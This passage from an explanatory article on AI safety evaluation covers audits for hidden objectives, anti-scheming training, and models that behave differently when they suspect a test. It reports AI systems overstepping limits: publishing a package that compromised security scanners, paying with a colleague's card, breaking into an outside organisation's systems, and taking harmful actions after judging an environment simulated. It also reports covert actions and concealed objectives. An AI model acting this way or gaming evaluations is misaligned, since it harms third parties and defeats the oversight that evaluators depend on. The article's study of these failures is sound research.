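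The Mythos 5 incident also raises the question of whose model of the world to use. In a model of the real internet, publishing the package made it very likely that security scanners would install it, and not publishing it made this impossible. Both quantities would be close to 1, which would be evidence that Mythos 5 intended to compromise the scanners. Yet according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 did not know that the security company existed when it uploaded the package. In a model of the world as Mythos 5 described it, there are no real scanners, so the event can't happen and the scope is zero. To choose between the two models, investigators have to know what the agent believed, which they were hoping to avoid. Varying the scenario could help distinguish intended effects from side effects. If Mythos 5 would not have published the package once its fictional target stopped installing software, compromising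 the scanners was a side effect.

### Auditing for hidden objectives

Developers also search finished models for hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, even when the graders were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using the training data, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and tools that read activations. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not.

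The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted what the teams were looking for. In the Claude incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, so even a perfect audit for hidden objectives would have found nothing. The problem was how far the models went to achieve an objective that everyone knew about.

Anthropic had not found the problem in its broader audits before release either. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the exercise's permitted scope. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released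 it. Anthropic now regards leaving out the practice as a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

The company has since added such exercises to its tests. It also built a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. This control shows that the test can detect at least one kind of dangerous model, though it can't show which other kinds the test would miss.

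### When a model takes its situation for a test

All these tests share a weakness, which is that a model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. Let t be the share of situations that it takes for tests, a its rate of bad behaviour in those, and b its rate in the others. The rate that researchers observe is

ta + (1 − t)b

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 per cent of the laboratory's tests, the researchers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real situations, it will misbehave in 19 per cent of them.

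Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, met this difficulty in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

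In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, the effect ran in the opposite direction for the Claude models. The newer Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right about this, so their attacks harmed nobody. In the formula, b was zero and all the harmful actions came from a. The same rates could therefore mean that the newer models are nearly harmless in the real world, or that they will do harm whenever they mistake it for a test. Which is true depends on t in real use, and the July incidents show that t can be high there too.

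Training may make this mistake more likely. Developers train models on many tasks that use imitation websites and programs, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation is usually right. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model using this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card because it believed the website was fake. More realistic tests would help, but an automated auditor has to invent every document and reply in them, and models often notice that they are invented. A simpler remedy is to train models to behave the same way whether or not they believe the situation is real, so that a and b are equal and t no longer matters. This is awkward for security tests, because their purpose is to have the model attack something.

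In a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked for deeper study of how models behave when they suspect a test, and of reasoning that conceals bad intentions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during testing in January, but nobody at Anthropic discovered this until August. METR's statement was still accurate, because the break-in did not happen in public use.
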